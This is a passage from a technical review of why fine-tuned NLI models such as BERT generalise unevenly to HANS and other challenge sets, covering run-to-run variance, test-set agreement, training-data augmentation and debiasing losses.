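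They then measured the convexity gap between every pair of models. For any segment of the line between two models, the barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the segment's ends. The convexity gap is the greatest barrier height on any segment. Grouping the models by this gap produced two clusters.

| Cluster | Models | MNLI | Contradicting lexical overlap pairs | Standard deviation on those pairs |
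|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

These figures imply that cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance on the lexical overlap pairs. The rest is variation within the clusters, mostly in the larger one, so two basins cannot fully explain why the copies differ.

Models in the two clusters seem to make different kinds of mistake. Those in the smaller cluster behave more as if they ignore word order and rely only on which words the sentences share. Those in the larger cluster are more sensitive to sentence structure, but tend to accept any complete clause of the premise as true. As a result, models that do badly on contradicting lexical overlap pairs often do better on contradicting constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues suspect that these better constituent scores reflect a failure to learn syntax, because a model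 that does not recognise clauses cannot follow a heuristic about them.

The two clusters also differ by half a point on MNLI, which is large compared with the spread within each cluster. The smaller cluster may therefore contain slightly worse models in general. Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters differ more clearly on the lexical overlap pairs than on MNLI, and that constituent accuracy falls as MNLI accuracy rises, which a difference in overall quality would not explain.

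The basins are also not completely isolated. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between good and bad models along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Networks along these paths did poorly on the lexical overlap pairs, so many sets of weights have low MNLI loss but generalise poorly. It is harder to explain why training often doesn't end at such weights.

They used models trained to recognise paraphrased questions to test whether runs can escape a basin. Models near the boundary sometimes moved to the better cluster late in training, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly settled there. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pre-training, did better on the lexical overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters. Training this architecture on MNLI therefore does not always produce the split.

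### Why HANS scores vary more than MNLI scores

Average scores normally vary less on larger test sets. HANS has three times as many pairs as MNLI's matched development set, yet its scores are much less stable. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) explain why in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, for which they trained eight NLI models ten times each and evaluated them on three standard sets and twelve sets built to analyse particular abilities.

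For BERT, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on the number test by Naik and colleagues. Every pre-trained encoder showed the same pattern. ESIM, an older model without pre-training of this kind, was about as stable on HANS as on MNLI after accounting for the sizes of the sets. A stable score can mean that a model fails consistently, since ESIM failed nearly all the contradicting pairs in the original experiment.

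Let C_i be 1 if a run labels pair i correctly and 0 if it does not. Accuracy on N pairs is the average of these values, and its variance over runs has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(C_i, C_j), where the second sum covers all pairs with i < j

The variance in a model's score across training runs has two parts. The first comes from each answer varying on its own, and shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from answers changing together. On HANS, the square roots of the two parts are 0.10 and 1.51 points, so nearly all the variance comes from answers changing together. On MNLI, they are 0.18 and 0.16 points.

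These figures also show how much independent information a test set provides about a run. Multiplying the number of pairs by the first part's share of the total variance gives

HANS: 30,000 × (0.10 / 1.51)² ≈ 130

MNLI: 9,815 × (0.18 / 0.24)² ≈ 5,500

HANS scores vary between runs about as much as they would if HANS had only 130 unrelated pairs, probably because its pairs are built from templates. A run that learns to handle "The senators mentioned the artist" will probably handle the other 999 pairs with the same structure. Zhou and colleagues found blocks of strongly correlated answers that match the templates, and most of the test sets with the least stable scores were generated by rule-based programs.

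Answers to examples from different templates can also be correlated across runs. The HANS examples with the highest covariance, 0.278, each paired an entailment from a clause after "though" with a non-entailment from a clause after "thought that". Ten runs can reach that covariance only if five get both examples right and five get both wrong. The successful runs may have learned something about which introductory words leave a clause's truth open.

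Scores also fluctuate during a single run. Across checkpoints, accuracies on MNLI and SNLI had rank correlations above 0.95. Correlations between these standard sets and the analysis sets were lower, especially for the word overlap and number tests. The checkpoint with the best MNLI score, which is the one usually kept, is therefore an almost arbitrary choice for some of the analysis sets.

### Do different test sets agree?

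Models that do well on one curated set often do well on others, as was true of the ten that Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared. We would expect this if out-of-distribution generalisation were a single ability. But when some models are better than others in general, scores on different sets rise together even if the sets test unrelated abilities.

The 100 BERT-large models of D'Amour and colleagues avoid this problem because they have the same design and nearly equal MNLI accuracy. Among them, scores on HANS had a rank correlation of at most 0.2 with scores on any of the stress tests. Scores on the negation and word overlap tests correlated with each other at 0.4 to 0.5, which makes sense because both tests add irrelevant text to the hypothesis. So a model that resists one shortcut is not necessarily more robust in general.

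Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked the same question about two families of open LLMs, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on only 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, in three runs, and tested it on seven other datasets. They removed neutral pairs, so random guessing scores 50%. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest and largest model in each family after training on MNLI. WNLI tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and PAWS contains sentences with rearranged words.

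| Model | MNLI | SNLI | WNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 65.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| OPT 30B | 89.0 | 86.8 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| OLMo2 7B | 75.1 | 67.1 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| OLMo2 32B | 87.4 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 53.7 | 69.2 | 61.5 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

In each family, the larger model scores higher on almost every test set, but which of the two largest models scores higher depends on the set. OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B are within 2 points of each other on MNLI, but OPT 30B scores 21 points higher on SciTail and 18 points lower on PAWS. OLMo2 32B has the best HANS score in the table, 61.5%, which is only 11.5 points above chance.

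Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation to remove the effect of overall quality:

1. During fine-tuning, record accuracy on the training task, s_t, and on each other dataset d, s_t^d, at a series of checkpoints t.
2. For each dataset, fit a regression f^d that predicts s_t^d from s_t.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the residual, e_t^d = s_t^d − f^d(s_t).
4. Correlate the residuals of two datasets over all the checkpoints.

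Suppose checkpoints with 80% accuracy on MNLI usually score 55% on HANS. If one of these checkpoints scores 60% on HANS, its residual is +5 points. If checkpoints with positive residuals on HANS also tend to have positive residuals on ANLI, the partial correlation is positive, and accuracy on the two sets varies together in a way that MNLI accuracy does not explain.

No pair of datasets showed a consistent relationship across models. The same two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not show stronger agreement, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made little difference.

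Part of this inconsistency may be noise, since there were only three runs and OLMo2 32B's accuracy on MNLI itself varied by about 12 points around its average. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so two unrelated curves can look correlated by chance. The experiment is a good reason not to infer success on one test set from success on another, but it does not prove that the sets measure unrelated abilities.

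Some test sets have also become too easy to be informative. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They collected combinations of training and test data from published studies of several language tasks. In 14 of these, at least one model scored over 90% on the original task and at most 3 points lower on the other test set.

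For NLI, the results depended on how the test data differed from the training data. Models trained on MNLI transferred well to SNLI but poorly to DNLI, which is based on dialogue. The best model scored 97.9% on the word-replacement pairs by Glockner and colleagues. On HANS, the best scores were 98.9% for lexical overlap, 70.3% for subsequences and 71.2% for constituents. If accuracy on supporting pairs was near 100%, as it usually is, the last two scores imply only about 40% on contradicting pairs. Testing only lexical overlap would wrongly suggest that the problem had been solved.

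### Out-of-distribution scores and shortcuts in question answering

An ordinary dataset from another source may reward the same shortcuts as the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They compared ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset. To measure reliance on a shortcut, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it does not, and calculated how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

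They then ranked the models by average reliance on five shortcuts and, separately, by score on each dataset. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
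| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five out-of-distribution sets were far less informative than SQuAD about how much models relied on shortcuts. On NaturalQuestions, τ was 0.09, so only about 55% of model pairs were in the same order as in the shortcut ranking. T5-large scored best on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but three other models relied less on shortcuts.

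Shared shortcuts partly explain this. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on TriviaQA or SearchQA, its accuracy fell by 15 to 16% on SQuAD questions that the shortcuts do not solve, compared with 3% for the version trained on SQuAD. A shortcut learned from one dataset can therefore improve a model's accuracy on another as well. But TriviaQA was also the best set for ranking models, so a dataset that teaches shortcuts can still be a good test set.

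The high agreement for SQuAD is consistent with the near-zero correlation between MNLI and HANS. The question answering models differ in size and pre-training, and better models tend to rely less on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of one model, which do not differ in this way. The question answering results cover only ten models and five known shortcuts, but they show why a different origin alone is not enough for a test set to expose a heuristic.

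### Choosing runs and reporting scores

Claims about an architecture or training method need several runs, because a score on HANS from one run describes only that trained network. Even five runs leave considerable uncertainty. With the standard deviation of 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found on contradicting lexical overlap pairs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of

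12 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 7.6 points

A method's apparent 10-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Adding more test pairs from the same templates would hardly help, because the model's answers to them change together between training runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately to show whether individual answers are unstable or whole groups change at once.

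Researchers need to report scores for each construction as well as averages. An average would hide the consistent failure on passives, and it would hide that some BERT copies tend to do better on constituent pairs because they handle syntax worse. For the same reason, a broad claim about generalisation needs results from several test sets that test different things.

Researchers also have to decide which checkpoint or run to report. Selecting by MNLI accuracy is fair but gives little control over the HANS score. Selecting by the HANS score inflates the result: if HANS scores are roughly normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 14 points above the mean, even though the method has not improved.

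Zhou and colleagues split each analysis set, chose checkpoints using 80% of the pairs and tested them on the remaining 20%. BERT-base's average on HANS rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the variation between runs hardly changed. A random split leaves the same templates in both parts, so the selected checkpoint may suit those templates without handling other sentences any better. Holding out whole templates would be a stricter check.

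## Experiments that change the training data

If BERT fails on HANS because MNLI contains too little evidence against the overlap heuristics, training the same network on different data should change the result. Researchers have added pairs that contradict the heuristics, removed the few already in MNLI, balanced the labels and generated new training sets.

### HANS-like pairs and withheld constructions

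McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the same thirty templates as HANS, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. None of the new pairs appears in HANS. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4%. DA, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the contradicting lexical overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4 to 66.0%.

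BERT could have achieved its perfect score by memorising the right answer for each template. To find out whether it had learned something more general, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each one they left six of the thirty templates out of the added pairs and tested the model on those six, where a general lesson about sentence structure would help but memorised templates would not. The table shows some of BERT's results.

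| Withheld construction | Example | Correct label | MNLI only | With the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Adverb | Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. → The lawyers advised the manager. | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Swapped subject and object | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
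| Clause under "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 49 | 100 |
| Clause under "because" | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

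The adverb results are the best evidence that BERT learned a general lesson from the added data. The same experiment left both kinds of adverb pair out of that data, so BERT must have learned elsewhere that "certainly" implies that the rest of the sentence is true and "probably" does not. Training on the other templates led it to apply that knowledge.

The training data also lacked both clauses under "if" and clauses under "because", but BERT rejected nearly every inference to these clauses. It seems to have replaced the crude rule that such clauses are always true with the opposite rule.

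For passives, each experiment withheld either the entailed or the non-entailed examples from the training data and kept the other kind. BERT trained without the entailed passives labelled all of them non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues suggest it had learned that any passive premise means non-entailment, because all the added passives had that label. BERT trained without the non-entailed passives made the reverse mistake, so in both cases it had learned a label for passives in general rather than who did what to whom.

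Across all thirty withheld templates, accuracy on contradicting pairs rose from 12 to 56%, while accuracy on supporting pairs fell from 97 to 73%. The measure d, which is zero for a model that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart, rose from about 9 to 28. d was 100 when the training data included every template, so most of that perfect score depended on having seen the particular constructions. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the averages are more reliable than the individual rows.

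McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparative sentences that Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues wrote in 2018. A typical premise is that a cat is not nastier than a dog, and its hypothesis swaps the two animals. HANS has no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary. Adding the HANS-like pairs to the training data raised accuracy on contradicting comparatives from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on supporting pairs was 100% throughout. Some of what BERT learned therefore carries over to new constructions, but this seems to depend on the sentences being short, like those in HANS.

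### A few hundred altered MNLI pairs

Instead of thirty thousand artificial template sentences, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer pairs, made from MNLI's own sentences. They were testing the earlier suggestion that BERT represents the relevant grammar but MNLI has few examples in which it matters, which they call the Missed Connection Hypothesis. If it is right, adding a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others.

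Min and colleagues' most successful method, inversion, takes a hypothesis from MNLI as the new premise and swaps its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the pair gets the label "neutral". Some of these labels are doubtful, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT-base 15 times on each version. They compared these models with the 100 copies of BERT trained on MNLI alone. The table gives average accuracy on HANS.

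| HANS pairs | MNLI only | +101 | +405 | +1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, contradicting | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| – swapped subject and object | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| – prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| – relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| – joined nouns | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| – passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Lexical overlap, supporting | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence, contradicting | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
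| Subsequence, supporting | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent, contradicting | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Constituent, supporting | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |

After 405 pairs were added to the training set, about 0.1% of its size, BERT much less often judged that a sentence entailed a copy of itself with the subject and object swapped. It also improved on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and nouns joined by a conjunction, which the added pairs were not designed to teach. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the grammar of the new pairs mattered. These results support the Missed Connection Hypothesis for the constructions that improved.

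The gain is smaller once the supporting pairs are included. For lexical overlap, d rises only from 24 to 50 with the largest set, because BERT also rejects more valid inferences. It rises from 4 to 8 for subsequences and from 12 to 15 for constituents. But accuracy on one subsequence construction, with pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary", rises from 2% to 50%. Overall HANS accuracy rises from 57% to 62%.

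BERT's handling of passives got worse in one respect after training with 1,215 inverted pairs. It accepted 87% of the invalid passive inferences but only 67% of the valid ones. A valid inference from a passive reverses the order of the two nouns, as does every inverted pair, so BERT may have partly learned that reversed nouns mean non-entailment. It must have learned something else as well, because it also improved on the invalid hypotheses about joined nouns and relative clauses, which keep the nouns in order.

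Min and colleagues suggest that pre-training may not have taught BERT enough about passives for a small number of examples to help. Adding passive versions of MNLI sentences to the training data did not help, and accuracy on contradicting passives was 1% with 1,215 of them. But BERT can learn the construction from direct examples. It labelled the HANS passives correctly when McCoy and colleagues trained it on both passives that entail the hypothesis and passives that don't.

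### The exceptions already in MNLI

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 MNLI pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* gives 241. The counts presumably differ because the three studies match words differently, but all are below 0.2% of the training set.

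To see whether models use these exceptions, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of MNLI's non-entailed pairs, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower accuracy. But 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs had high rather than complete overlap. The removal also made overlap a more reliable sign of entailment, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the 727 pairs.

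After training on all of MNLI, a BERT-base with random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS, compared with 62.5% for the pre-trained version. Both were trained on the same exceptions, but only the pre-trained model benefited. Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps a model generalise from a few exceptions but does not let it handle patterns that never appear in training. This fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since a network that already distinguishes subjects from objects needs only a few examples to learn that the distinction affects the label.

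To measure how late models learn such exceptions, Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base and tracked its accuracy on unseen non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap. Accuracy on these pairs levelled off around the tenth pass through the data, compared with the fifth for MNLI as a whole. Standard fine-tuning stops after three or four passes.

How many exceptions a model needs depends on how hard the pattern is. QQP, a set of paired questions from the website Quora, contains 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. Models trained on it still do badly on PAWS, whose sentence pairs also rearrange the same words. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 pairs from each test set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and have more complex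 grammar.

Data from other tasks can help models learn from MNLI's exceptions. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI together with SNLI, QQP and PAWS, which raised its HANS accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%. Nearly all the gain was on lexical overlap, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, while accuracy on subsequences stayed at about 53%. Of MNLI's 727 exceptions, 85% also fall in the lexical overlap category. RoBERTa-base, which was already better at learning from the exceptions, gained nothing from the extra data.

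A second, more precise removal experiment used paraphrases. A BERT trained on QQP with help from other datasets scored 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 exceptions from QQP lowered this to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing 727 exceptions from MNLI, one of the other datasets, had little more effect than removing random pairs. The other datasets seem to help mainly by making the exceptions in QQP easier to learn from.

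Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, present evidence that seems to contradict this account. They used an existing method that continues training BERT on "forgettable" pairs, the roughly 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model never learned, or learned and then forgot. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on contradicting HANS pairs from 29.3 to 55.9%, and lowered its accuracy on supporting pairs only from 98.5 to 91.8%. The improvement was almost the same when Rajaee and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with complete overlap from the subset.

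They infer that these exceptions are not the main reason the method works. However, BERT had already trained on all of MNLI, including the exceptions, before it trained on the subset, so their result doesn't settle whether BERT could have improved without training on the exceptions at all. That question is closer to what Tu and colleagues tested. The result does show that training on other difficult pairs can improve performance on HANS, even when those pairs look nothing like the ones in HANS.

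### Balancing overlap across the labels

Another way to weaken the heuristic is to make overlap useless for predicting the label. Delbari and Pilehvar sorted MNLI's training pairs into 100 bins by the percentage of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. In each bin they kept equal numbers of entailed, neutral and contradictory pairs, which left 235,000 of the 392,000 pairs. They trained BERT-base five times on the original set and five times on the balanced one.

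| Training set | MNLI | HANS, supporting | HANS, contradicting | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.7 | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 |
| Balanced | 81.6 | 79.1 | 48.8 | 63.9 |

Balancing made BERT answer "entailment" less often but no better at identifying when that answer was right. Its share of "entailment" answers fell from 83% to 65%, while d went from 30 to 28. Accuracy rose by 16 points on contradicting pairs but fell by 19 points on supporting pairs, and the overall score fell by about one point, well within the variation between runs.

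Other changes to the training data did improve this ability. The table compares their effects on BERT-base, using averages over the three heuristics.

| Change to the training data | Supporting (s) | Contradicting (c) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap balanced across labels | 98 → 79 | 32 → 49 | 30 → 28 |
| 1,215 inverted pairs added | 98 → 86 | 15 → 38 | 13 → 24 |
| Extra training on forgettable pairs | 99 → 92 | 29 → 56 | 28 → 48 |
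| HANS-like pairs added, tested on withheld templates | 97 → 73 | 12 → 56 | 9 → 28 |
| HANS-like pairs added, tested on the same templates | 97 → 100 | 12 → 100 | 9 → 100 |

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that if the overlap heuristic were the primary cause of BERT's bias, balancing the training data should have improved its results on HANS. In their balanced set, one pair in three is an entailment at every level of overlap, so overlap does not help predict entailment. BERT still predicted entailment for about two thirds of HANS pairs, which is good evidence that unequal label counts are not the whole problem.

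The experiment is weaker evidence that MNLI's data are not the cause, because balancing by discarding pairs adds no information about grammar and may remove some. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* reports 69 neutral and 172 contradictory pairs with complete overlap in MNLI. Cutting each label to 69 such pairs would leave 138 neutral and contradictory ones instead of 241. The balanced set is also 40% smaller, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to overlap. A random subset of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

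Most of the balancing also affects pairs on which BERT has no strong bias towards entailment. Rajaee and colleagues tested an MNLI-trained BERT on SNLI pairs with different amounts of overlap. On non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 13.3% when overlap was complete but 83.0% when overlap was between 80 and 100%. With little overlap the bias was reversed, and BERT recognised only 55.5% of the entailments. A training set with equal labels in every bin might reduce this reversed bias, but HANS cannot measure the effect because it has no pairs with little overlap.

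Experiments with artificial data show how a network can stop using a shortcut without learning the feature it should use instead. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*) trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a "strong" feature, such as whether any number occurs twice in a row. In the original 200,000 training sequences, the strong feature always appeared with a "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2. The researchers then added sequences with only the weak feature, which correspond to HANS pairs that contradict the overlap heuristics.

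Adding counterexamples made the network less likely to rely on the number 2, but did not significantly affect its ability to recognise the strong feature alone. The outcome depended on how hard the strong feature was to detect. When the strong feature was the presence of the number 1, a few counterexamples were enough. When it was a repeated number anywhere in the sequence, the network stopped using the shortcut but often failed to use the strong feature properly, even with as many counterexamples as ordinary examples. BERT's results after balancing look similar, but the comparison is loose because this network had no pre-training, and BERT may already encode much of the grammar it needs.

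A strong enough link between lexical overlap and entailment in the training data can produce the failure, even though removing the link from MNLI does not fix it. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* describes further training of MNLI-trained Llama-2 7B models on generated pairs, chosen so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on contradicting lexical overlap pairs fell towards zero.

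### Generated and filtered training sets

Researchers can also have a language model write new training pairs and keep only those that do not reinforce known cues. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write pairs in the style of MNLI and discarded those that another model could not label confidently. They then built a training set in batches, and before adding each batch they used the z statistic to find the features most strongly tied to each label, including single words, hypothesis length and word overlap, and rejected pairs with those features.

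The filter matters because a generator copies the cues in its training data. When Wu and colleagues trained a generator on SNLI without correcting for this, the filter rejected about 85% of its output, so they also trained the generator to avoid producing pairs like the rejected ones. Training BERT-base on the best version of their MNLI data, which had 744,000 original and generated pairs, raised its average HANS accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7% but lowered its accuracy on matched MNLI development pairs from 83.9% to 82.6%. RoBERTa-large gained less on HANS, rising from 75.7% to 78.7% with a version that kept all of MNLI.

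Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 and crowdworkers to build *WANLI*, a dataset of 107,885 pairs. They started from MNLI pairs on which RoBERTa-large's confidence kept changing during training, since such pairs often contain exceptions to simple cues. They gave GPT-3 groups of five pairs that seemed to need similar reasoning and asked it for more of the same kind. They kept the half of the output on which RoBERTa-large's predictions had varied most, and crowdworkers labelled these pairs and corrected some of them.

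The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large with different training sets.

| Training set | Pairs | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 |
| MNLI and Wu and colleagues' generated pairs | 754,000 | 80.5 | 33.4 |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 |

Training on WANLI alone worked better than training on WANLI and MNLI together, so adding more pairs can make generalisation worse when most of them are easy. WANLI's hypotheses also contain fewer cues to the label. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an MNLI sample of the same size. The researchers did not vary the steps separately, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples, the generator and the human review each contributed. They also report only overall HANS accuracy, which does not show whether accuracy on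 supporting pairs fell.

Having people edit existing pairs has been less successful. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* cites a 2020 study in which training on counterfactual revisions did not improve out-of-distribution generalisation for NLI. Such revisions can also strengthen existing cues, according to the same paper.

Later work has examined generated data that was not carefully filtered. In the 2025 experiments with Llama-2 7B, a generator fine-tuned on MNLI produced complete overlap in 3.9% of its entailed pairs, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. Exceptions to the overlap rule also became more common, so the rule was only slightly more accurate in the generated data (91.7%) than in MNLI (89.9%). Further training on a random sample of the generated pairs did not consistently lower HANS accuracy, although training on original MNLI pairs instead usually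 gave better results. *SEA-NLI* (2026) cites more recent studies in which generated data aimed at unfamiliar domains or complex examples improved robustness.

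## Experiments that change the training objective

Researchers can also leave MNLI unchanged and modify the loss so that pairs a heuristic already solves contribute less to training. This approach, called debiasing, gives more weight to the few pairs that contradict the heuristic. It tests whether those pairs are enough to train a model not to rely on the heuristic.

### Training against a known heuristic

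Most debiasing methods begin with a bias-only model, a simple classifier that sees only the features behind a heuristic. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) targets the overlap heuristics with a linear classifier that sees five features of each pair, including the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of it. Methods that target cues in the hypothesis use a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. The main model, usually BERT, then trains on the full pairs with a loss that depends on the bias-only model's predictions. At test time, the main model runs without the bias-only model.

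Let p_y and b_y be the probabilities that the main model and the bias-only model give to the correct label y. The simplest method, reweighting, uses the loss

loss = −(1 − b_y) log p_y

A pair that the bias-only model solves with a probability of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its weight, while one to which it gives 0.05 keeps 95%. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raise the weight to a power γ, which they normally set to 2:

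loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y

This "debiased focal loss" lowers the two weights to 1% and 90%.

Reweighting helps little when the bias-only model gives the correct label about the same probability on every pair. Clark and colleagues built a version of MNLI in which an added token usually ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every pair, so the weights were nearly uniform. On test pairs with random tokens, reweighting reached 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training.

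A second method, the product of experts, reached 77.3% on the same test. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the results to sum to one, and computes the loss on the combined probabilities q:

q = softmax(log p + log b)

loss = −log q_y

Suppose the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. The bias-only model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the main model gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.45, 0.0125 and 0.0125, which sum to 0.475. The combined probability of entailment is 0.45 / 0.475 = 0.947, and the other two labels get 0.026 each.

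| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Product loss | Ordinary push on the entailment score | Product push on the entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.69 | 0.05 | up 0.500 | up 0.053 |
| Neutral | 1.39 | 3.64 | down 0.500 | down 0.947 |

The last two columns show why learning shifts to the contradicting examples. Training changes the weights according to the slope of the loss. For the main model's score for a label (its value before the softmax), that slope is the combined predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. When entailment is correct, the combined prediction is nearly right, so the main model hardly changes. When neutral is correct, the combined prediction is badly wrong, and only the main model can fix it because the bias-only model's output does not change.

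If both models gave the probabilities above on all of MNLI's 2,158 supporting and 261 contradicting pairs for lexical overlap, ordinary training would push the entailment score up by a total of 1,079 and down by 131. The product would push it up by 114 and down by 247. These pairs would therefore strengthen the main model's tendency to predict entailment in ordinary training but weaken it under the product. The bias-only model already accounts for how often overlap goes with entailment, so the main model can reduce the loss further only by learning what distinguishes the exceptions.

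He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same loss by adding the two models' scores, so that the main model learns whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. They also tried deleting every pair that the bias-only model labels correctly. When the bias-only model was based on word overlap, this lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 51.7%, and BERT then rarely predicted "entailment" on HANS. The deletion probably reversed the cue, since most of the remaining high-overlap pairs were non-entailed.

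The product is strictly justified only if, for a given label, the cue is independent of everything else in the pair. When the rest of the pair shows that the cue is unreliable, the main model can learn to cancel the bias-only model's prediction, and it keeps doing so after the bias-only model is removed. In a synthetic test of this by Clark and colleagues, the main model gave the label suggested by a random cue an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. Their "learned-mixin" method lets the main model adjust the bias-only model's influence on each pair by multiplying log b by a learned weight. This fixed the problem in the synthetic data, but the main model can also set the weight near zero and go back to using the cue itself, so a further penalty is added to discourage this.

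### Softer targets

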